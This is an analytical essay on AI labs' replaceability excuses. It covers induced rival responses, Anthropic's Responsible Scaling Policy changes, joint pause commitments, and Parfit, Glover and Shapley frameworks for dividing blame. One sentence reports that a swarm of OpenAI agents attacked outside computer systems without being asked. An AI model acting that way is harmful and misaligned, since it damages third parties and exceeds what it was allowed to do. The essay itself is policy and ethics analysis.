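The author is replying to people who blame the safety movement for starting the AI race and assume that without the movement, the world would have had more time and just as much concern about safety. In the story, the author concedes that the founders sped AI up, by years in the early stages, but argues that the extra years would have been worth little, because people would have spent them unaware of the problem and progress would have been faster once it came.

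The author says that a story is not evidence. Its ending also relies on a convenient assumption about chips. Much of the actual investment in AI chips came in response to language models. To keep chips plentiful without that boom, the author supposes that European regulators push ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, into licensing its technology to other firms during the pandemic. Without some such event, a world that discovered language models late would probably have fewer chips to train them on, and the final acceleration would be gentler.

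The story also removes more than Altman could have by declining to start one lab in 2015. DeepMind would still have existed, and Bostrom would still have published his warnings. At least some of the awareness of risk that the story credits to the movement would have survived, so it can't justify founding OpenAI in particular. A defender of that decision needs a reason to think that the lab itself made people more careful than their reading already had.

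### Early founders and later ones

Very few people in 2015 thought general AI was worth working on directly. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many safety researchers, considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. People worried about safety did a small share of AI research at the time, but they made up a much larger share of the few people trying to build general AI. So when one of them founded a lab, there were few others who might have founded it instead.

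The chance that somebody else steps in, p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, rises quickly with the number of possible founders, n. If each has a 20 per cent chance (q) of stepping in, the chance that at least one does is 36 per cent with two possible founders and about 99 per cent with 20. The share of a new lab's money that is diverted from similar labs also rises as those labs multiply. A donor in 2015 who wanted an independent lab aiming at general AI, outside Google, had hardly anywhere else to send the money, while an investor with the same wish today can choose among several companies. The replaceability argument for founding a new lab was therefore much weaker when Altman relied on it than it is now.

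This argument has two limits. First, reaching the frontier now costs so much that few new founders can attempt it, however many would like to. In December 2018 Musk was already telling OpenAI that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed "billions per year immediately". The most likely substitute for a new frontier lab is now an existing lab that grows somewhat bigger. Second, original thinkers may be no more common than before. Many researchers talk about general AI today because it has become respectable, and some critics think that the few who work out for themselves what comes next still contribute disproportionately to speeding up progress.

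Hindsight makes this harder to judge, because an event looks more inevitable once it has happened. It now seems obvious that any competent lab would have pursued large language models by about 2020. Yet Musk, who knew OpenAI from the inside, put its probability of success at zero when he left in 2018. He thought only Tesla could hope to compete with Google, and that even Tesla would probably fail. If the success of language models had been as predictable as it looks now, he would have been well placed to foresee it.

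Hindsight can also exaggerate a founder's effect. People ask what caused ChatGPT because it succeeded, and each step that led to it then looks decisive, including steps that others were about to take. Christiano thought Habryka was making this kind of mistake. He listed nine other influences on AI investment, including Google's early reluctance to scale up and the surprising effectiveness of transformers, and complained that if their effects were estimated Habryka's way, they would add up to far more than the total to be explained. He put the disagreement down to temperament, saying that he tends to think "fundamentals matter more" and that Habryka sees events as more contingent and random.

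## When one developer's choice changes what the others do

Estimates of how much money a founder adds, or how much sooner an idea arrives, usually take the rivals' plans as given, as step 3 of the replaceability argument does. If those plans depend on the founder's decision, the estimate also has to include the induced response, meaning whatever rivals and investors do only because of that decision:

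total effect = effect with rivals' plans held fixed + induced response.

Suppose a new lab spends $1 billion a year, and its staff and money would otherwise have done the same work inside existing companies. With those companies' plans held fixed, the founding adds nothing. But suppose four rivals, each spending $5 billion a year, react to the new competitor by spending 10 per cent more (all invented numbers). That adds

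4 × $5 billion × 0.10 = $2 billion a year.

In response to the new lab, other developers increase their total spending by twice its budget. So a lab can speed up the field even if others would have done all of its work anyway.

The $2 billion counts only if the substitute would not have provoked the same reaction. If another start-up would have announced the same model in the same week, the rivals would have reacted to that one instead. The money would count if the substitute would have kept the model inside a large company, where competitors would never have seen it. If the rivals would have raised their budgets a year later anyway, the new lab has caused one year of extra spending, not a permanent increase.

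### Why rivals respond

One way a developer can influence others is by showing that something works. Suppose a company is considering a $100 million project that would bring in $300 million if it succeeded, and gives it a 20 per cent chance of success. The expected return is $60 million, so the company turns the project down. Then another lab demonstrates a working system. The company now puts the chance at 90 per cent, which raises the expected return to $270 million, and it goes ahead. This can happen even if the other lab doesn't publish its method.

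Investors learn from the same demonstration and fund the lab's competitors and suppliers as well as the lab itself. An established company may also join the race, even if it expects no new profit from it, because it fears that staying out will no longer protect the profits it already has.

Each new entrant also makes it less plausible that the field will slow down, so a developer or government considering holding back expects to gain less by it. Anyone who enters the field because "someone else will build it" therefore makes that claim a little more true.

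ChatGPT's release affected other developers in several of these ways. In December 2022, three weeks after it came out, Nico Grant and Cade Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. Google already had LaMDA, so it was responding mainly to the release and the public's interest in it. If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have caught the public's attention anyway, ChatGPT brought this response forward by only a few months.

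### Entrants that discourage or improve their rivals

A new developer can also lead others to do less. A new lab may win the customers or the chips that a rival was counting on, and the rival may cut back. A would-be founder who sees three well-funded labs may decide there is no room for a fourth. Inflection and xAI both started after Anthropic, which suggests that frontier AI was not yet crowded enough to deter founders with access to a lot of money.

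Anthropic's case for its own existence relies on a different response, in which rivals copy its precautions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives an example from recruiting. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

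The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted such frameworks. They add that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

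Other labs followed Anthropic in writing safety policies, but they might have done so without it. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined the company, had worked with the evaluation organisation METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea, so another lab might have gone first. The claim that rivals would have built the same models anyway raises the question of whether they would also have written the same safety policies.

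A company can prompt others both to copy its precautions and to speed up. Amodei says that setting an example works best for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also accepts that a company can influence others from behind, though less strongly. The case for leading therefore depends on whether the extra influence is worth the extra acceleration, and nobody has measured either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces others to race both to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and to the top, which he considers a bad deal because he thinks even the precautions at the "top" are badly inadequate.

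### The case against pausing alone

A developer considering a pause also has to predict how its rivals will respond, and Anthropic's prediction changed its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy set required safeguards for each level of capability, and Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready.

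The promise always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, was broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because the risk Anthropic added would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the United States government to regulate.

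In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which starts from the premise that the danger to society depends on all developers together. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

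The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The general promise to pause is gone. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, for instance, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Several commitments remain that do not depend on competitors:

- Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones against helping people make chemical or biological weapons. These include automatic filters, limits on access and security controls.
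- It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks.
- It will publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though the goals themselves are not binding.
- If the risk from other companies' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.
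- About once a year, an outside party will check whether the company followed its main procedures.

Even these are not permanent, since the board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

The requirement for board approval applies to what Anthropic calls "marginal risk analysis", the argument that its own models add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". By calling those risks unavoidable, Anthropic assumes step 3 and treats its rivals' conduct as fixed, although elsewhere in the policy it says it hopes to improve that conduct by "example-setting". Its example could also make their conduct worse. Williams and Freund worry that others will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without matching Anthropic's new reporting.

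Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in remarks to TIME, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Kaplan said the company felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". He also said Anthropic should not drop out if others go ahead and it is not "contributing any additional risk". If a leading lab's progress gives its rivals a reason to hurry, that situation is rarer than it sounds. In the 2024 escape clause, Anthropic had claimed only that the extra risk would be small.

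### Karnofsky's defence and Mowshowitz's criticism

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the policy was meant to push companies to build safeguards, to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He says it was never meant to make a careful company slow down while others didn't. He thinks that if Anthropic paused alone in the political climate of early 2026, it would look alarmist, its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money, and some companies not far behind would see the pause as an opportunity.

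Mowshowitz answers that when the company best known for caution publicly endorses "race logic" and declares cooperation impossible, others become less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and those who want to go ahead regardless feel encouraged. Karnofsky replies that the message is true. He believes no frontier company would slow down much because of such a policy, so regulators should learn that they can't leave safety to the companies. Neither offers much evidence for his prediction of how rivals react, and Karnofsky declines to name the companies he has in mind.

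His second argument is that a lab may be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its stronger protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during such a period might seem to be raising a false alarm. Williams and Freund see more value in a pause as a signal. They think it could have prompted action on the collective problem, whereas a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk while justifying release will not get the same reaction. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

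Karnofsky also argues that the old rules distorted judgment inside the company. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from theft by governments in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much. Staff were therefore under great pressure to conclude that a model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz, by contrast, fears that without the threat of having to stop, Anthropic will invest too little in precautions. Karnofsky thinks most of the policy's force came from everyone knowing that the leadership had publicly set a goal. He argues that embarrassment and poor performance reviews can still motivate people, and he expects them to work harder towards goals they can reach.

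The angriest part of the dispute is about trust. Mowshowitz says that people relied on the old promise and that Anthropic broke it. He quotes Habryka, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to abandon them. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it was binding. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, goes further and concedes that many staff showed poor judgment in presenting the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. His colleague Sam Bowman says that Anthropic misjudged what the political environment would be like, but that the new commitments still have "some heft" because outsiders can verify more of them.

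Mowshowitz does not think that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, and he would rather it openly changed that commitment than broke it later. But he argues that the company must face consequences for breaking its word, one of which is that its future promises will count for less. That matters for coordination, which depends on companies believing each other.

He also objects that Anthropic used to reserve the right to lower its safeguards only if another developer reached a threshold first, but is now willing to reach it first itself. Version 3.0 partly supports him. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the speed of AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But if its lead is narrow, it may go ahead without waiting for a competitor to do so first.

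Karnofsky's case is strongest against a fixed promise that the company could not keep. It doesn't establish that a pause would have no influence on others. He agrees that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance. Anthropic later made the same point in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of its commitments require it.

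### Three labs that each gain little by pausing

Suppose three labs are level with one another and pick up each other's ideas. If one pauses, the other two reach a dangerous capability a month later than they would have. If two pause, the third needs three extra months. If all three pause, the capability arrives 24 months late, when a fourth developer catches up. (These numbers are invented.)

| Labs that pause | Delay, in months | Months added by the last lab to join |
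|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 |

Each lab can truthfully say that if it paused while the others carried on, it would gain only a month. Someone who added up the three statements would expect a joint pause to gain three months, an eighth of the true figure. The statements are all true, but each describes a world in which the other two labs keep going. They say nothing about a joint pause, so they can't show that one would be futile. (How much of the 24 months to credit to each lab is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

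The value of pausing alone also changes if the others might follow. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one lab's pause leads both of the others to stop, and that otherwise they carry on as before. Then

expected delay = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 24) = 3.3 months,

more than three times the delay with the rivals' plans held fixed. Karnofsky's worry can be put in the same terms. If the pause sends staff and investors to the other two labs, and this speeds them up by more than a month, the capability arrives sooner than if nobody had paused.

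### When a belief in inevitability makes itself true

Now suppose that the three labs have to decide at the same time, and that each is willing to pause for an expected gain of at least six months. If a lab thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that both of the others will pause, and that otherwise neither will, its own pause adds 21 months if they pause and one month if they don't. The expected gain is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 21) = 3 months, so it carries on. If all three labs think this way, none of them pauses, and their pessimism seems justified. If each had put the chance at 50 per cent, the expected gain would have been 11 months and all three would have paused. The two cases differ only in how likely each lab thinks the others are to pause, and the tipping point is a 25 per cent chance.

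In his January 2026 essay, Amodei calls the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". But he also writes that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the moment people invented the transistor. The two claims are compatible because a technology can be inevitable eventually without being inevitable this decade, and a pause is meant to change when it is built.

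He calls a stop "untenable" because AI is worth too much and no one has a way to enforce a halt on authoritarian governments. If he is right, those governments would carry on whatever people in California believed, so his prediction would be accurate without being self-fulfilling. But he thought a common legal framework could handle the race among companies in democratic countries. The essay therefore supports Anthropic's refusal to promise a long unilateral pause much better than it supports the idea that American labs can't slow down together.

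By September, Amodei had changed his position and was calling for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf doesn't trust the industry to police itself, but he too rejects inevitability, arguing that regulation changes what companies find profitable. In November, Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", while insisting that developers need to slow down. What leading developers discuss as possible had shifted within a year, which is a reason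 to distrust confident claims that restraint can't happen.

### "We stop if they stop"

A lab that is willing to join a joint pause but fears pausing alone can make a **conditional commitment**, a promise to act if others do. Anthropic's current policy contains one. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own models until it can. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any single competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but does not commit to delaying anything in the meantime.

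A promise to stop if others stop can leave everyone waiting. Suppose three labs each promise to stop if the other two stop. They keep their promises if all three stop, but also if all three carry on. One solution is to make the promise depend on signatures instead of actions. Each lab signs a commitment to stop on a set date, and the commitments take effect only if all three labs sign. A lab then loses nothing by signing first, because it is free to continue if the others don't sign.

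The labs would also have to agree on what counts as stopping. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the release of its newest model (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also limited employees' use of the model and planned to experiment with a two-week wait before using frontier models to train their successors. If a lab delayed only the release, it could keep using its best model to build the next one, so rivals would have reason to ask for limits on internal use as well.

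Each lab also has to be able to see whether the others are complying, which is difficult when the most advanced models are inside the companies. Karnofsky considers this a serious weakness of commitments that depend on competitors. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so they can check how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic has already let in METR and others, according to Johnson. For a joint pause, every lab would need such evaluators, and they would have to be free to tell the other labs about a breach.

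Reliable information may be enough to bring about a joint pause if each lab prefers one to a race and races only because it expects the others to. But a lab that would rather keep going while the others stop will break an agreement to pause unless it faces a penalty. Karnofsky thinks some companies are like this, and does not regard the race as mainly a coordination problem. If labs promise to pause only if every competitor does, one such company can keep the rest from pausing. A workable agreement might therefore let the others continue developing only if the holdout is close enough behind to make their pause pointless.

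So far, the November delay is only a weak test of the claim that restraint by one company achieves nothing. Johnson reports that Anthropic meant it partly to encourage other companies to call for a larger halt. But the delay is short, at six weeks, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The delay hardly meets that standard, though Amodei says it could last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

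Amodei suggests that Congress could let a federal standards centre decide when a pause is warranted. American labs would then not have to rely on each other's voluntary promises to stop. He also notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law limits agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A national law would not bind developers abroad, so governments would have to make the same conditional promise to each other, and they would need a way to inspect each other's AI projects.

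## Dividing credit and blame among developers who are each replaceable

Suppose five labs are about to finish the same model, and any one of them would be enough to produce it. If one lab had stayed out, the model would have arrived on the same day, so that lab's counterfactual impact is zero. The same is true of each of the other four. The five individual impacts therefore add up to zero, even though the model would not exist without the five labs.

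### Causes to spare

An outcome can have more causes than it needs in two ways, and the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example of each. In **overdetermination**, several causes are present and each would have been enough for the outcome. For example, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. In **preemption**, one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can. For example, X tricks someone into drinking a poison that kills within minutes, but Y kills the victim painlessly before the poison takes effect.

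Most cases of "someone else would have built it" are preemption, because labs rarely finish at the same time. Usually one lab builds the technology first, and a rival either builds it later or no longer needs to.

Petersson (2004) argues in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that people misjudge preemption when they equate causing something with making a difference to it. Y caused the victim's death and X did not, even though Y made no difference to whether the victim died that evening. Similarly, a lab that builds a model has caused it to exist, however many rivals were ready to build it.

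Petersson also describes a proposal by David Lewis that brings the two ideas closer together. On this view, a cause has to affect whether, when or how something happens. A lab that releases a model eight months before its rival would have is then a cause because it changed the date, even if the model would have existed anyway. But this condition is very easy to meet. A cool breeze that slightly alters a bullet's path also affects how the victim dies, and few people would call the breeze a cause of death. A lab can therefore qualify as a cause even if it changed very little.

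### Glover's bandits

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his first example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly says that someone else would otherwise do the work. Glover points out that if this is a good excuse, it covers almost any wrong, even contract killing, since someone else will always be willing to do it.

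He separates the claim that an act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. Against the first, he tells a story in which 100 armed bandits enter a village where 100 unarmed people are sitting down to lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. The next week the bandits have qualms, until they notice that every plate holds 100 beans and that nobody would miss a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from each plate. In the English text, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes, they leave "pleased to have done no harm".

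Each bandit has eaten 100 beans, the same as the week before, and the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that if it takes a hundred acts like mine to do noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of that harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of class notes on the paper, records a student's objection that a share can still be too small to make anyone's act wrong, such as one driver's share of the smog over Los Angeles. Another student thought Glover meant only to show that we cause harm more often than we think.

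The bandit example is a good reply to an engineer who says that one person in a lab of 1,000 hardly counts, but not to an engineer who would be replaced. If one bandit had stayed at home, every villager would have kept a bean. But if a spare bandit had been waiting to take his place, his staying at home would have changed nothing.

Glover saw this, and he answers "someone else will" by looking at side effects. The scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, while the next applicant probably doesn't choose jobs by how useful they are. A refusal on principle may also make weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues. Some of these effects feed on themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. For example, a small party that loses votes looks less likely to win, and so loses more. The pessimism that keeps labs from pausing together works in a similar way. But Glover admits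 that side effects won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and little hope of other work may find that they favour taking the job. (Reasons to refuse that don't depend on consequences, such as integrity, belong to the next section.)

### Parfit's five mistakes

Parfit called his chapter on these problems "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". The mistakes are:

1. Crediting each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves.
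2. Judging an act only by its own effects, and ignoring the effects of the set of acts it belongs to.
3. Ignoring very small chances of very large effects, as a nuclear engineer would by dismissing a one-in-a-million risk of killing a million people.
4. Ignoring very small effects on very large numbers of people.
5. Ignoring effects that are too small for anyone to notice.

Glover's bandits make the last of these mistakes. In Parfit's own version, a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of a thousand victims.

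The second mistake, counting only an act's own effects, matters most for replaceable labs. X and Y shot the victim at the same moment, and neither made a difference to whether the victim died, so on this view neither did anything wrong. Parfit thinks this is absurd. He argues that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He defines the group who do the harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. That group includes X and Y but not Fred Astaire, even though the victim would also have lived if all three had acted differently.

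This rule bears on labs that say they are building AI only because others will. Parfit describes a third case, in which X has again poisoned the victim. Y can save another person's life, but only by doing something that kills the victim at once, and Y does it because the victim is about to die anyway. If X hadn't used the poison, Y wouldn't have killed anyone, so X alone did the harm and Y acted rightly. A lab that says it joined a race it could not prevent, to make the result better, claims to be in Y's position. That claim is true only if the lab would have stayed out if the others had.

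Suppose two labs each say, truthfully, that they would stop if the other did. If either had stopped and the other had found out in time, both would have stopped, so each lab's counterfactual impact is the entire result. The replaceability excuse can work for one lab only if the other would have gone ahead regardless.

### Objections to judging acts in sets

Petersson reports two objections. Frank Jackson thinks that people who judge acts by their consequences have no reason to consider the second mistake a mistake. Ben Eggleston accepts that it is one, but argues that Parfit is now saying that merely taking part can be wrong, even when it adds nothing. That is hard to reconcile with Parfit's view that it doesn't matter what share of a result goes to each member of a group. Petersson replies that X and Y aren't guilty just because they belonged to the group. Each fired a shot of a kind that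 tends to kill, which is a fact about the individual shot as well as the group.

Another problem is that there may be no single smallest group. Parfit imagines five people standing on a platform to work a lift that will save 100 trapped miners, when only four are needed. The rescue would have failed if any two of them had stayed away, so ten different pairs fit the definition. Parfit acknowledges that his rule needs an addition to handle this.

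Parfit imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. Someone who arrives with another pint and knows the cart is full has no reason to add it, because the group is already too large. Parfit gives this rule for groups that do good. If it also applied to groups that do harm, it would excuse any lab that joined late, knowing enough others were already at work.

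The principle also fits preemption less well than overdetermination. It depends on what would have happened if several people had acted differently, but a rival that never started building a model, although it would have, hasn't done anything. Including it in the group would mean blaming it for what it was willing to do.

Parfit later gave up the principle. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. On his new view, whether an act is wrong, in the sense that deserves blame, depends on what the person had reason to believe about its effects. If X and Y knew nothing of each other, each acted wrongly because each expected to kill. If they had agreed to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to shoot. If each merely expected the other to shoot, holding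 fire could not make things worse and might save a life, as long as there was any chance that the other would hold fire too.

In the remaining case, each developer is certain that the other would build the system. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem in *Do I Make a Difference?*: a theory that judges acts by their results can condemn an act only if it makes a difference. Nefsky describes one response, which is to argue that the act does make a difference, or at least might. For AI labs this is usually correct, because a substitute is seldom certain to appear.

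Labs can reply that they lose something by holding back, while a shooter loses nothing by holding fire. Parfit allows that when one party acts differently alone, and gives something up without achieving anything, the outcome is slightly worse. What each party should do then depends on what the others are likely to do. Karnofsky sees a pause by Anthropic alone as this kind of case.

The draft also denies that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. Parfit writes that two murderers don't each deserve half the blame that a single murderer would. By the same reasoning, five labs that knowingly release a dangerous model don't each deserve a fifth of the blame.

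### When the impacts add up to more than the total

Counterfactual impacts add up to too little when labs are replaceable, but to too much when people need each other. Suppose two founders start a company that does 100 units of good (or harm), and neither could have started it without the other. Each founder's counterfactual impact is therefore 100, and the two add up to 200, twice what the company did.

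Giving each founder credit for 50 can lead to worse choices, as another of Parfit's rescue cases shows. Four people can save 100 miners, but all the miners will die if any of the four stays away. One of the four could instead save 50 other people alone. An equal share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, so someone who compared shares would leave to save the 50, and the 100 miners would die. Parfit says that each of the four really does save 100 lives, "not by himself, but with the help of the others". In the same way, both figures of 100 for the founders are correct, but they can't be added together.

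This weakens Christiano's objection that measuring every influence on AI investment the way Habryka measured ChatGPT's would give a sum far larger than the total investment. Such a sum would indicate an error if each influence worked separately. But if the investment needed both the transformer and a company willing to release a chatbot, removing either one would have prevented it, so the counterfactual impact of each is the whole investment. Christiano may still be right that Habryka's figure was too high, but the sum alone isn't enough to establish that.

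### The Shapley value

The **Shapley value** divides a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. It comes from game theory, where it was devised to share out a payoff. Winter Conference in Statistics' *Explainable AI* (2024) introduces it with three people who share a taxi in the same direction. Alone, Amy would pay $6, Bob $12 and Claire $42, and the shared ride costs $42. Amy adds $6 to the fare if she gets in first and nothing otherwise. She is first in a third of the possible orders, so her Shapley value is $2. The same method gives $5 for Bob and $35 for Claire, so the three shares add up to the full fare.

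Now take two AI labs (with invented numbers). Lab A alone would bring a certain capability forward by 10 years, compared with a world that has neither lab. Lab B alone would bring it forward by 8 years, and together they bring it forward by 11. The counterfactual impacts are

Lab A: 11 − 8 = 3 years,

Lab B: 11 − 10 = 1 year.

They add up to 4 years, so 7 of the 11 years have gone missing. The missing years are the ones that either lab would have supplied without the other. To find the Shapley values, list the two orders in which the labs could have started and average what each adds:

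| Order | Lab A adds, in years | Lab B adds, in years |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| B, then A | 11 − 8 = 3 | 8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The Shapley values add up to 11. The method is the same with more contributors, but the number of orders grows quickly, from two for two labs to 120 for five. If the five labs at the start of this section are identical, each gets a fifth of the result.

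### Sempere's case for using it

In *Shapley values*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2019) argues that people who work alongside others should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact, partly because this avoids strange results about credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Suppose ten people each replicate GPT-2 and publish it, and the first copy does all 10 million units of damage. None of the ten made a difference, given the other nine, but each has a Shapley value of minus 1 million.

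The method also treats early and late arrivals alike. A donor can't claim all the credit for a project by waiting until someone else has paid for most of it. Someone who would add nothing, whatever the order of arrival, gets nothing, and equal contributors get equal amounts. The Shapley value is the only method that has these properties, makes the shares add up to the total, and meets a technical condition about combining separate projects.

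Sempere also argues that using Shapley values leads to better decisions. Suppose twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 units, in which each of them is indispensable, or each do a separate project worth 10. Everyone's counterfactual impact would be 100 in the joint project but only 10 in a separate one, so people who maximised counterfactual impact would all join and achieve 100 in total. Their Shapley values would be 5 each in the joint project and 10 each in separate ones, so people who maximised Shapley values would work separately and achieve 200.

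That is the right result if all twenty are free to choose and all follow the same rule. But if nineteen have already committed to the joint project and the last person leaves for a separate one, that person gains 10 units and the world loses 100. This has the same structure as Parfit's rescue with four people. Sempere asks readers whether there is a case where the Shapley value gives a nonsensical answer and the counterfactual gives a correct one. This is such a case when the values are used to guide the twentieth person's choice. If the twenty can talk to each other, they can make the better choice without dividing the credit, by comparing the 200 units from separate projects with the 100 from the joint one.

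Replaceable people can go wrong in the same way. If four people are already on Parfit's platform, a fifth adds nothing but would have a Shapley value of 20 lives. If the fifth person could save ten people elsewhere, maximising their Shapley value would leave those ten to die. An eleventh person who publishes GPT-2 does no further damage but has a Shapley value of about minus 0.9 million. That might be a reasonable share of a fine, but it isn't a reason to expect that not publishing would protect anyone.

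Shapley values can also give credit to people who did nothing. If an employer has three equally good applicants for a post worth 100 units, Sempere calculates 75 for the employer and 8.33 for each applicant, including the two who aren't hired. (For seven applicants, he gives the employer 85.7, which is the figure for six. The correct figure is 87.5.) In another of his examples, a charity spends $1 million on bed nets, and a government department that would otherwise have spent $500,000 on them has no other use for the money. The department gets $250,000 of the credit, though it buys no nets. Its share is a quarter rather than half because it would have bought only half as many nets. If a lab built a model that a rival would otherwise have built, the rival would get half the blame.

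The shares also depend on how one divides up the contributors. Suppose Lab A is a research team and a cloud company, and neither can do anything useful without the other. With three contributors instead of two, Lab B's Shapley value rises from 4.5 to about 5.7 years, and the team and the company get about 2.7 each. Nobody has done anything different, and Lab B's counterfactual impact is still one year. Sempere found the same effect in an example about vaccination, where splitting a government into ten agencies cut the share of the small charity working with them from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000. He asks whether all this is bean counting, and says he has no good answer.

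### Which measure answers which question

The different measures conflict only if one expects them to answer the same question. In the example of the two labs, they come apart as follows:

| Question | What answers it | Answer for the two labs |
|---|---|---|
| Should Lab B start, given that Lab A will? | Lab B's counterfactual impact | It adds 1 year of acceleration |
| What would an agreement or a law that stopped both labs achieve? | The counterfactual impact of the two together | 11 years of delay |
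| How should the labs split the cost of preparing for earlier AI? | Shapley values, if both accept the list of contributors | 6.5 parts to 4.5 |
| Who built the system? | The history of what each lab did | Whichever lab built it, even if the other would have |
| How much blame does each lab deserve? | What each knew and intended (on Parfit's later view) | No calculation from the 11 years |

Someone deciding whether to found Lab B should therefore use one year, adjusted for any induced response, because the other 3.5 years in the lab's Shapley value would happen anyway. But that figure isn't an argument against a law covering both labs, just as a lab's gaining only a month by pausing alone isn't an argument against a joint pause.

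The difference also matters for safety reports. If both labs in the example used the "marginal risk analysis" that Anthropic's policy allows, one would report that it had brought the capability forward by 3 years and the other by 1 year, and both would be accurate. A regulator who added the two figures would think the labs had together brought it forward by 4 years, when they had brought it forward by 11.

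## Whether replaceability excuses taking part

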